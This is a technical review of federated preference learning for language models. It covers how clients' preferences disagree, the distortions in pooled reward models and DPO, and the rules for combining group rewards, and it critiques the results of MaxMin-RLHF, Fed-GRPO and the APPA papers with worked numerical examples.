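The weight $\lambda_k$ was 0.1 for the first client and rose in steps of 0.2 to 0.9 for the last. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds, and after about 1,500 samples it was higher than that of a centrally trained model. These results come from a single random seed, so the advantage over the centrally trained model could easily be due to chance.

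These five clients had only mildly different preferences, since all of them rewarded positive, fluent reviews and differed in how they weighted sentiment and fluency. The average of their rewards is half sentiment and half fluency, the same as the middle client's reward. Including a client that rewarded negative reviews would have made the test harder.

### Personalization against shared performance

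Fan and colleagues define a client's personalization score $P_k$ as the KL divergence between its policy after local training, $\pi_k$, and the shared policy. They then prove a lower limit on $J_g$, the average task reward that the shared policy earns:

$$J_g \ge \frac{1}{K}\sum_k J_k^0(\pi_k) - \frac{C}{K}\sum_k \sqrt{P_k}, \qquad C = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,(R_{\max} + \lambda H_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

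Here $J_k^0(\pi_k)$ is the task reward that client $k$'s own policy earns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest task reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The shared policy can do much worse than the clients' own policies only if the clients' policies have moved far from the shared one.

The limit is too loose to be much use. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the maximum reward per step, including feedback, is 1. The total reward under any policy is then at most 10, but $C$ is about 283. If every client has a personalization score of 0.01, the guarantee falls by 28, which is more than the largest possible total reward, so it guarantees nothing.

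A further theorem states that as $\lambda$ grows, personalization increases in proportion to $\lambda^2$ and shared performance falls in proportion to $\lambda$. The proof gives only an upper bound on personalization and a lower bound on performance, so it limits how much performance could fall but does not show that it falls.

The experiments did not directly measure the trade-off between one client and the group either. On MovieLens, Fan and colleagues used the ranking correlation as a proxy for personalization, and it rose with average accuracy. In the review experiment, the client with $\lambda_k = 0.9$ had the largest gain in sentiment and a noticeable loss of fluency, which is a trade-off between two qualities of the text. Measuring the trade-off between client and group would require training several federations with different values of $\lambda$ and comparing their shared policies.

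### Federated GRPO

Much recent work on federated reinforcement learning for language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), often replacing preferences with answers that a program can check. The policy writes a group of responses to each question, and each response gets a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then favours responses with a high advantage, $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, the comparison gives no training signal. A client with many examples may therefore contribute little if its questions are too easy or too hard. *Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) weights clients by the spread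 of their rewards instead of their number of examples, and also has them focus on questions where they lag behind the other clients. It was tested with five clients, each holding mathematics problems of one difficulty level. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-3B scored 39.1% with Fed-GRPO, 37.1% with FedAvg, 37.5% with local training and 40.2% with centralized training. *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead favours clients that have improved on their own past rewards, and reports gains of 0.7 to 3.0 points over the best baseline on a set of reasoning problems. In both studies, clients may find different questions hard, but the same answers count as correct for all of them. *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is slightly closer to a setting with differing preferences, because clients share a reward for accuracy but have different rewards for things like format. It beat plain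 averaging by up to 2.0 points on GSM8K and up to three problems on HumanEval. GRPO can also use rewards learned from preferences, as *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* does with its clients' reward models.

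## What it means for clients' preferences to disagree

Suppose two phone users ask the same question and compare the same two answers, one short and one detailed. They disagree about this pair if one of them would usually pick the short answer and the other would usually pick the detailed one. Let $p_c(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ be the probability that client $c$ prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. Clients $a$ and $b$ disagree about the pair if

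$$p_a(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) > \tfrac{1}{2} > p_b(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The definition concerns what clients would choose, which their data may not show. Two clients can disagree even if they have never labeled the same pair of responses. If they gave the same pair opposite labels, they may still agree, because one of them may have tapped the wrong answer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) uses a graded measure instead, the total variation distance between two groups' preferences. For a single pair of responses, this is $|p_a - p_b|$. Clients who prefer $y_1$ with probability 0.95 and 0.6 are 0.35 apart, but a model that writes $y_1$ suits them both. Clients at 0.55 and 0.45 are only 0.1 apart, but they prefer different responses, though only slightly.

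### Differences that can pass for disagreement

Clients do not disagree merely because their prompts differ, as the hospital's and the bank's do. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that in ordinary non-identical data, clients would agree on the labels even though their inputs differ.

Clients may also judge by different criteria. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, 80% of the simulated users preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Each group was nearly indifferent to the other's criterion, so a short, positive review would have suited everyone. Clients with different criteria disagree only on pairs where those criteria favour different responses, such as a long positive review and a short negative one.

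Label noise can also produce opposite labels. If every client prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.7, two clients who each judge the pair once will give opposite labels 42% of the time, even though their underlying preferences are the same. Asking the same clients again would help distinguish noise from real disagreement, because a settled preference should recur more consistently than a slip.

A label does not record how strongly a client feels. One user may find detailed answers slightly tedious, while another cannot use them, and both choose the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, stronger feelings make choices more consistent, but the effect soon levels off. A client whose scores for two responses differ by 5 picks the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time, and doubling the difference raises this only to 99.995%.

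*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the client's identity, the criterion used to judge the responses, a lapse of attention or the day of the week. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has to give that response the same score in all of these contexts.

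### Two groups and one reward

Suppose group A picks response 1 with probability 0.9 and group B picks it with probability 0.1. A reward model trained on group A alone would score response 1 higher than response 2 by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and one trained on group B alone would score it lower by the same amount. If both groups' labels go into one reward model, its scores depend only on the pooled preference. The last column below gives the probability of response 1 at DPO's optimum, assuming the reference model writes the two responses equally often and $\beta = 0.1$.

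| Share of group A | Pooled preference for response 1 | Reward gap | Policy's probability of response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 96.2% |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 99.99997% |

When the groups are equal in size, the reward gap is zero, as it would be if every client were indifferent, even though every client here has a firm preference. When group A makes up 75% of the clients, the pooled preference is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ and the gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Both values would be the same if every client picked response 1 with probability 0.7. So it is impossible to tell from the pooled labels for this pair whether the 30% of choices against response 1 came from noise or mostly from a minority with the opposite taste. A federated method could distinguish the two cases because each client's choices stay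 together on its own device, but averaging the clients' models does not use this grouping.

The pooled preference of 70% is how often clients pick response 1 when they see both responses, while 99.98% is how often the policy writes it. The second figure is so much higher because, with a small $\beta$, DPO has to shift the policy's odds a long way to fit even a mild preference. Here the log-ratios must differ by $0.85/0.1$, or about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of response 1 by roughly 4,800. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would write response 1 exactly 70% of the time.

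Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the general rule for two responses. If a share $p$ of the population prefers response $y$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

$\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The reference model has some influence, but usually too little to offset this. If it wrote response 2 nine times as often as response 1, the trained policy in the 75% case would still write response 1 in 99.8% of samples.

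Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the distortion comes from the KL penalty and remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Stopping training early makes the policy less extreme but doesn't change the optimum it is moving towards. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

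If the 30% was noise, the policy's near-certainty is in effect a majority vote that corrects people's mistakes, which Slocum and colleagues acknowledge can be useful. But if the 30% came from group B, a quarter of the clients almost always get the response they would reject nine times out of ten.

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both propose penalties that let the policy match the population's preferences, so it would write response 1 about 70% of the time. Members of group B would then get the response they prefer 34% of the time instead of 10%. But members of group A would get theirs 66% of the time instead of 90%, and the average over all clients would fall from 70% to 58%. Matching the population's preferences is therefore fairer to the minority but satisfies fewer people overall.

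### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. It relies on these assumptions:

1. Clients belong to groups. Group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the population and has preferences $p_u$, but the reward model does not receive the group as an input.
2. There is enough data for the reward model to reproduce the pooled preferences, $p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$.
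3. Every reward is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response, and the feature vectors have length at most $D$.
4. Policy training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective.

A group's alignment gap is how much worse the resulting policy does than the best policy for that group, measured with the group's own reward. The theorem gives a lower bound:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}$$

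Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the group differs from the others, $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L_\pi$ is a constant from the analysis of the objective.

With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the distance between their preferences, which is 0.8 in the worked example. When the groups are split 75/25, the pooled preference of 0.7 is 0.2 away from group A's and 0.6 away from group B's. Each distance equals $0.8 \times (1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is that group's share. The pooled reward's error is therefore three times as large for the smaller group.

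With more groups, the theorem guarantees a gap only for a group that is the furthest from some other group. Suppose three equal groups prefer response 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The pooled preference is 0.5, which matches the middle group exactly, so that group has no gap and the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

The bound's exact form looks doubtful. The proof sketch squares the error in the reward, which should also square $\varepsilon$ and $1-\eta(u)$. The printed bound contains only their first powers, which is a stronger claim when these numbers are small. The bound may also be very weak in practice, because $\lambda_\psi$ is close to zero whenever some features nearly duplicate others.

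The word "impossibility" also overstates the theorem, which compares a shared policy with one made for a single group. If two groups want opposite answers, no shared policy can match the best policy for each group, however it was trained. The theorem does not show that another way of training a shared policy would do better, and it does not apply to a reward model that receives the client's identity.

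To test the result, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users and trained single reward models on different mixtures of them:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority (%) | Accuracy for minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

The minority does badly even at 2:1, as the theory predicts. But the two groups' accuracies in the first row add up to 137%, which suggests that the groups did not disagree completely. If they had given opposite labels to the same test pairs, every correct prediction for one group would have been wrong for the other, and the sum would have been 100%. The groups must have judged different pairs or agreed about many of them.

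### Pooled rewards follow a Borda count

With three or more responses, a pooled reward model can put them in a surprising order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response $a$ is its average probability of winning a comparison:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the pooled probability that $a$ beats $b$. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, or 0.5.

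Suppose 60% of clients rank a short answer first, a medium one second, and a long one third. The other 40% rank the medium answer first, the long one second, and the short one third. The short answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so voting theorists call it the Condorcet winner. But the medium answer beats the long one every time, which gives it a Borda count of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the short answer and 0.30 for the long one. The reward model scores the medium answer highest.

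This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the medium answer last. A bigger worry is that the outcome depends on the long answer, which almost nobody should receive. If the clients had compared only the short and medium answers, the short one would have won. In a federation, the result could therefore change depending on which responses happen to be on clients' devices.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite set of responses, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, also notes that a language model, unlike an election, has a vast space of possible responses and changes as people compare them. The Borda count is therefore best seen as the target of pooled training, and a particular reward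 model may rank responses differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling clients' preferences is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. The learned scores then rank responses by their average value to clients. This condition covers ordinary label noise, but not cases where a minority cares much more about one response than about others.

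One published example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If these students make up 80% of users and each loses 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20, then mentioning it adds 3.2 units per user on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model gives higher scores to answers that omit it.

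Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can correctly rank responses by average value for every population. They assume that each comparison comes from an unidentified person and records only which response that person valued more.

### How much average value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best average value that any allowed policy could give users, divided by the average value they get from the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while at 4 users might get only a quarter of the average value that was possible.

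In their model, each user $i$ gives every response a value $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by an individual Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(a) - u_i(b))\big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how reliably people pick what they value more. Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. The model covers a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. DPO and RLHF give the same policy in this setting.

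They also analyse Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. It treats training as a game between two policies, each kept within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. The goal is a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other policy within that limit.

For large $\kappa$, the bounds are:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
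|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about $\kappa$, at most of order $\kappa^2$ | at least exponential in $\kappa$ |
| Nash learning | about $\kappa/2$ | about $\kappa/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\kappa/2$ | at least about $\kappa/2$ |

At $\kappa = 5$, the exact bound for Nash learning is 2.53, which guarantees users at least 39% of the best possible average value. Without a KL limit, the guarantee for RLHF is 16%.

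The bound in the last row comes from differences in how strongly users feel. Take $\kappa = 5$ and suppose 20% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group picks $a$ 99.3% of the time, and the second picks it 38% of the time because their preference is weak. Averaged over all users, $a$ is picked almost exactly 50% of the time, so every comparison looks like a coin toss. Response $a$ is worth about two and a half times as much to the average user as any other, but no method can detect this from one comparison per user.

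RLHF's exponential losses also require a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the policy can write. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve some response $c$ that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model then ranks two ordinary responses, $a$ and $b$, mainly by how each did against $c$. A tiny group that strongly prefers $b$ can push its score above that of $a$, even though $a$ is far more valuable on average. The KL limit keeps the policy away from $c$, so the policy chooses $b$.

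This is a concern for federations because clients' preference pairs often contain responses from other models. If the compared responses come from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues have only the milder lower bound of about $\kappa$, and they do not determine the exact distortion.

Distortion is a worst-case measure, so these results do not show that Nash learning would beat DPO on a particular dataset. Distortion also measures only the average, so a policy with no distortion could still serve a small group badly if this raised the average for everyone else.

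The results are also less discouraging for federations than they first appear, because a client who makes many comparisons reveals much more than a stranger who makes one. For users who make several comparisons, Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound only for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other. A method that uses all of each client's comparisons might do better. With enough repeated comparisons from one client, a Bradley-Terry model could recover that client's values up to a constant.

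### Disagreeing clients in experiments

Researchers have created clients with different preferences in several ways, and not all of them involve disagreement:

| Data | What a client is | Who decides the labels |
|---|---|---|
| SHP, split by topic | A mixture of Reddit topics | Reddit voters |
| HH-RLHF, split by criterion | A holder of only helpfulness or only harmlessness pairs | Crowdworkers |
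| TL;DR summaries, split by annotator | One annotator | That annotator |
| Pew surveys, split by country | One country | Survey respondents |
| Synthetic styles | A simulated user with fixed tastes | The researchers |

SHP is the weakest example of clients whose preferences disagree. Reddit votes determine every label, so Wu and colleagues' clients have different prompts but no preferences of their own. A cooking forum may reward a different style from a legal one, but a model can usually infer the topic from the question and match its style to it.

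Koo and colleagues gave half of their clients only the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and the other half only the harmlessness pairs, and describe the two sets as conflicting. Workers answered a different question for each set. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the data, they picked the more helpful and honest of two responses in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The same worker could have labelled both sets without any change of preference.

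Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness half and a third on both. On ordinary helpfulness pairs, the combined model was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model, so mixing the criteria reduced accuracy only modestly. The criteria conflicted much more on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. On these, the helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%, so the two specialised models must have disagreed on at least 48.7% of the pairs. Koo and colleagues' split therefore contains some real conflict, but it is concentrated in requests where helping would do harm.

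Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to detect hidden context without knowing the criterion. Their reward model gives each response a mean score and a variance, and they calculate the share of total variation that the means explain. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A client or server could use the same check as a warning sign, but a low share could come from noise, mixed criteria or disagreement.

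The TL;DR data is the most natural of the five, since each client is a real person judging summaries, but it is hard to tell whether clients disagree because their tastes differ or because they make mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the data, annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. We would expect this rate either if everyone had the same taste but chose the worse summary by mistake 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but 16% of people had the opposite taste on each pair.

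The researchers behind the dataset also agreed with each other 73% of the time, but this rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Many of their disagreements were therefore probably oversights or unclear cases, though people may also defer to colleagues in a discussion. Taking the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This increase does not show whether the minority was careless or had different tastes, because a majority vote would help in either case.

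A better test is whether an annotator's past choices help predict their later ones. Kim and colleagues adapted a jointly trained reward model to each of their 34 annotators, which improved its accuracy by less than 4 points, compared with about 45 points in the best case on their synthetic data. This suggests that the annotators had some lasting differences in taste, but not large ones. The disagreement in this dataset is real, as Kim and colleagues say, but Wu and colleagues are probably right that it matters little.

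Pew's surveys contain much clearer disagreement, because people in many countries answered the same questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses 2,554 of these questions and treats each country as a client. Each client's data is the share of respondents who chose each answer. *PluralLLM* (2025) also uses groups from the Pew surveys as clients, training on 60% of the groups and testing on the rest. *APPA* (2026) adds OpinionQA, which covers demographic groups within one country.

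Survey results can differ between countries without the countries having opposite preferences. If 60% of one country and 80% of another choose the same answer, the majorities agree. A country's average also does not show disagreement among its people, who would be separate clients in a federation of phones. More importantly, a survey answer is an opinion about the world, not a choice between two responses from an assistant. Two people with opposite views on religion might both prefer an assistant that explains each view fairly.

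Clients' preferences are certain to disagree only in the synthetic data. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two responses to each of 52,000 prompts. Half of the pairs contrast an elementary explanation with a PhD-level one, and half contrast a humorous response with a serious one. The 40 simulated clients are divided into four groups, one for each combination of preferred level and tone. The clients seem to share no prompts, since giving each of them 650 pairs per contrast uses up all 26,000 pairs available for that contrast. But if two clients with opposite tastes received the same pair, they would always label it differently.

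With equal groups of clients, a shared model's accuracy before any adaptation was about 20% for those who wanted elementary, serious answers and about 80% for those who wanted PhD-level, humorous ones. The two figures add up to 100%, as expected from a design in which the groups want opposite things in every respect.

This certainty makes the data less realistic. The simulated clients never make mistakes, have no mild preferences and keep the same taste on every subject. A real user might want elementary explanations of tax law and expert ones in their own field, and might enjoy jokes except when asking about an illness. Finding four clearly separated groups in this data is therefore much easier than grouping real people by taste.

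## Rules for combining clients' rewards

A single policy for clients who disagree needs a rule for resolving their disagreements. In FedDPO and FedRLHF, this rule is implicit in the averaging of parameters and hard to identify. The rule is easier to inspect and change if clients score each response and the server combines the scores with an explicit formula.

### A shared predictor with private examples

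Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki have developed this design in three papers, beginning with *PluralLLM*. Each client is a group, such as a country in the Pew surveys, and the groups first train a preference predictor together. The predictor, a small transformer, reads a few survey questions with one group's answers and predicts how that group would answer a new question.

The groups train the predictor with FedAvg, so they all end up with the same parameters. The predictions still differ between groups because each group supplies its own examples, which stay private. A pooled reward model cannot vary its predictions by group.

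Srewa and colleagues describe federated training of the predictor as 46% faster than centralized training because it converged in 634 rounds rather than 1,180 epochs. But each round contained six local epochs, so every group made about 3,800 training passes, more than three times as many as in centralized training. Keeping the data apart did no visible harm, as the federated predictor matched the answers of unseen groups about 4% better, though the extra training may explain that improvement.

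The trained predictor then acts as each group's judge while the server trains the policy:

1. The policy answers a batch of questions, and the server sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group scores the answers, using the predictor and its own examples.
3. The groups return their scores, and the server merges the scores for each answer into one reward.
4. The server updates the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

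The groups send only one number per answer, but they have to be available throughout training, as in any design where the judges stay with the clients.

### What each rule values

Suppose three groups give a response rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.60, the minimum 0.30 and the maximum 0.90. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules that connects all three:

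$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r_1, \dots, r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

The log-mean-exp rule, or alpha rule, approaches the minimum of the clients' rewards as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity and the maximum as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Park and colleagues define it as the average at $\alpha = 0$. For example, if the rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and $\alpha = 5$, the mean of $e^{4.5}$, $e^{3}$ and $e^{1.5}$ is 38.2, so the combined reward is $\log(38.2)/5 = 0.73$.

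Now suppose the policy could also write a blander response that all three groups rate 0.5:

| Rule | Uneven response (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | Bland response (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | Uneven |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | Bland |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 | Uneven |
| $\alpha = 5$ | 0.73 | 0.50 | Uneven |
| $\alpha = -5$ | 0.47 | 0.50 | Bland |

The average is the utilitarian choice. A gain of 0.1 counts the same whichever group receives it, so a large benefit to one group can justify a loss to another. The minimum is the egalitarian choice, which Chakraborty and colleagues adopt for MaxMin-RLHF. Maximizing it makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, and gains to other groups don't count. The maximum depends only on the best-served group's reward, which is hard to defend as fair to the others.

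A negative $\alpha$ gives priority to the worse off but still counts everyone. At $\alpha = -5$, a small gain for the group at 0.3 counts about 20 times as much as the same gain for the group at 0.9. Choosing $\alpha$ means deciding how much total satisfaction to give up to help the worst-served groups. All these rules count each client equally regardless of its size, so with countries as clients, Canada has as much influence as India.

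Park and colleagues justify the alpha rule with six axioms from social choice theory. One is the Pigou-Dalton principle, usually taken to mean that moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one should not lower the merged reward. The alpha rule satisfies this only when $\alpha$ is zero or negative. At $\alpha = 5$, evening out the three rewards to 0.6 each lowers the merged reward from 0.73 to 0.60.

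These rules also assume that the groups' scores are comparable, but separately trained reward models have no common zero. Suppose the third group's model scored everything 0.7 higher. The uneven response would then get 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, and the bland one 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2. The minimum rule would switch to the uneven response, although nobody's preferences had changed. The uneven response would still have the higher average, by 0.1, but multiplying one group's scores by ten could change which response has the higher average. Srewa and colleagues reduce the problem by giving all groups the same predictor and the same scoring formula. Park and colleagues mention another option, Nash's bargaining solution. It multiplies together each group's gain over its own worst outcome, so neither the zero nor the scale of a group's scores affects the choice.

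The server needs an accurate estimate of each client's reward, whichever rule it uses to merge the scores. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from imperfect estimates has a lower bound that depends on how many comparisons each person makes, and that adding more people does not reduce this bound. This is discouraging for a federation of phone users with a dozen preference pairs each.

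The result also depends on whether the server takes the minimum for each response or for the policy as a whole. Suppose two groups want opposite answers. Answer A earns a reward of 1 from the first group and 0 from the second, answer B earns the reverse, and a vague answer earns 0.4 from both. If the server takes the minimum for each response, as Srewa and colleagues do, the vague answer scores highest because A and B both score 0. But a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time earns an average of 0.5 from each group. Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum of the groups' average rewards, so apart from the KL penalty their objective favours this mixture. Choosing between a reliably vague answer and an equal chance of a good or a useless one is another ethical decision.

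### The fairness index

Srewa and colleagues judge the rules partly by a fairness index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) devised for computer networks, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*. If $n$ users receive amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, none of them negative, the index is

$$f = \frac{\big(\sum_i x_i\big)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{CoV}^2}$$

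where CoV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If 10 of 100 users share all the bandwidth equally and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10.

The rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a Jain index of $3.24/3.78 = 0.86$. If the policy got worse until every group's reward was 0.3, the index would rise to its maximum of 1, although two groups had lost and none had gained. Raising the highest reward from 0.9 to 1.0 instead lowers the index to 0.83. Jain and colleagues made clear that the index measures equality, and they left users to decide what to equalise.

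That decision has a large effect on the result. The index depends on where the scale starts, because adding the same amount to everyone's reward raises it. If the three rewards are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the index rises from 0.86 to 0.98. Measuring distance instead of similarity matters even more. For two groups, distances of 0.05 and 0.10 from their ideal give an index of 0.90, while the corresponding similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.999. The index is therefore of little use without the average and worst-group scores.

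### The December 2025 comparison

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa and colleagues compared the rules by training Gemma-2B with PPO, using the countries in the Pew surveys as clients. The model either predicted the share of a "typical group" that would choose each answer option or ranked the options. Each country's reward measured how close the output came to that country's predicted answers. Although a single output has to serve every country, one that falls between their answers can score fairly well with all of them. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may be relatively easy to align across groups.

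They also proposed an adaptive rule that favours groups the policy has served badly so far. If $h_g$ is group $g$'s past alignment score, its weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

and the merged reward is $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$. When the fairness index reaches 0.9, the server uses a plain average instead.

With past scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, so the rule almost ignores the two better-served groups. With past scores of 0.90 and 0.88, the second group gets only 22% more weight than the first. Unlike Park and colleagues' $\alpha$, the weights $\alpha_g$ are always positive, so the exponential slightly favours higher rewards, and only the weights help groups that lag behind. With many groups, every $\alpha_g$ is small and the formula is close to an ordinary weighted average.

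The ethical idea is to compensate groups over time, so it is acceptable for a group to do badly on one question if it has done well on others. A group with unusual opinions may keep a high weight indefinitely because no shared answer suits it, and any group could gain weight by under-reporting its rewards.

In the ranking task, the Borda reward gives credit for each option in the right position, with more for the higher positions. Training on this reward gave the following results:

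| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest fairness index and average score, but plain averaging had the highest score for the worst-served group. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule had the highest worst-group score, at about 0.61, but that number is its average score. They make the same mistake with other measures. The differences between rules are small enough that they could be chance, which could explain why the minimum rule had the lowest worst-group score of the four even though it trains on the lowest reward.

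The paper also handles distances inconsistently. In the prediction task, two of the "rewards" are distances between the model's prediction and the group's answers. They are the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Both are zero for a perfect match, but PPO maximises reward, so the formulas as printed would train the model away from every group's answers. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.10 to 0.05, so the code presumably reversed the sign.

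Whether the rules worked as intended depends on where the distance was turned into a reward. They did if each group made the conversion before sending its value. If the server instead reversed the sign after merging, the minimum rule picked the smallest distance, which belongs to the best-served group, and the adaptive weights favoured groups that were already doing well. The results table does not show which happened, because it mixes the two directions. For example, it gives the starting model's worst-group Wasserstein distance as 0.08, which is better than its average of 0.10.

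The adaptive rule probably never took effect with the Wasserstein and cosine rewards, the two that Srewa and colleagues recommend combining with it. The starting model's fairness index was already 0.98 on Wasserstein distance and 0.97 on cosine similarity, both above the 0.9 threshold, so the server would have used a plain average throughout. The results fit this explanation. For example, the worst-group score measured by rank correlation was 0.21 under both the adaptive rule and averaging with the Wasserstein reward, and 0.19 under both with the cosine reward.

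### APPA

*APPA*, the third paper, corrects several of these problems. Each distance $d$ becomes a reward of $1 - d$, and cosine similarity now runs from 0 to 1, so a higher reward is always better. The threshold for plain averaging rises to 0.99, which keeps the adaptive rule active for most of training. A group's history is now a moving average that gives 80% of the weight to its previous value and 20% to the latest rewards, so one unusual batch has little effect.

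Srewa and colleagues tested three models on the Pew surveys and on OpinionQA, whose groups are American demographics. The table gives worst-group scores, based on Jensen-Shannon similarity for prediction and the Borda score for ranking. The starting model had supervised training on the most common answers but no reinforcement learning.

| Task | Model | Starting model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
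|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, Pew | Gemma-2-2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Ranking, Pew | Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
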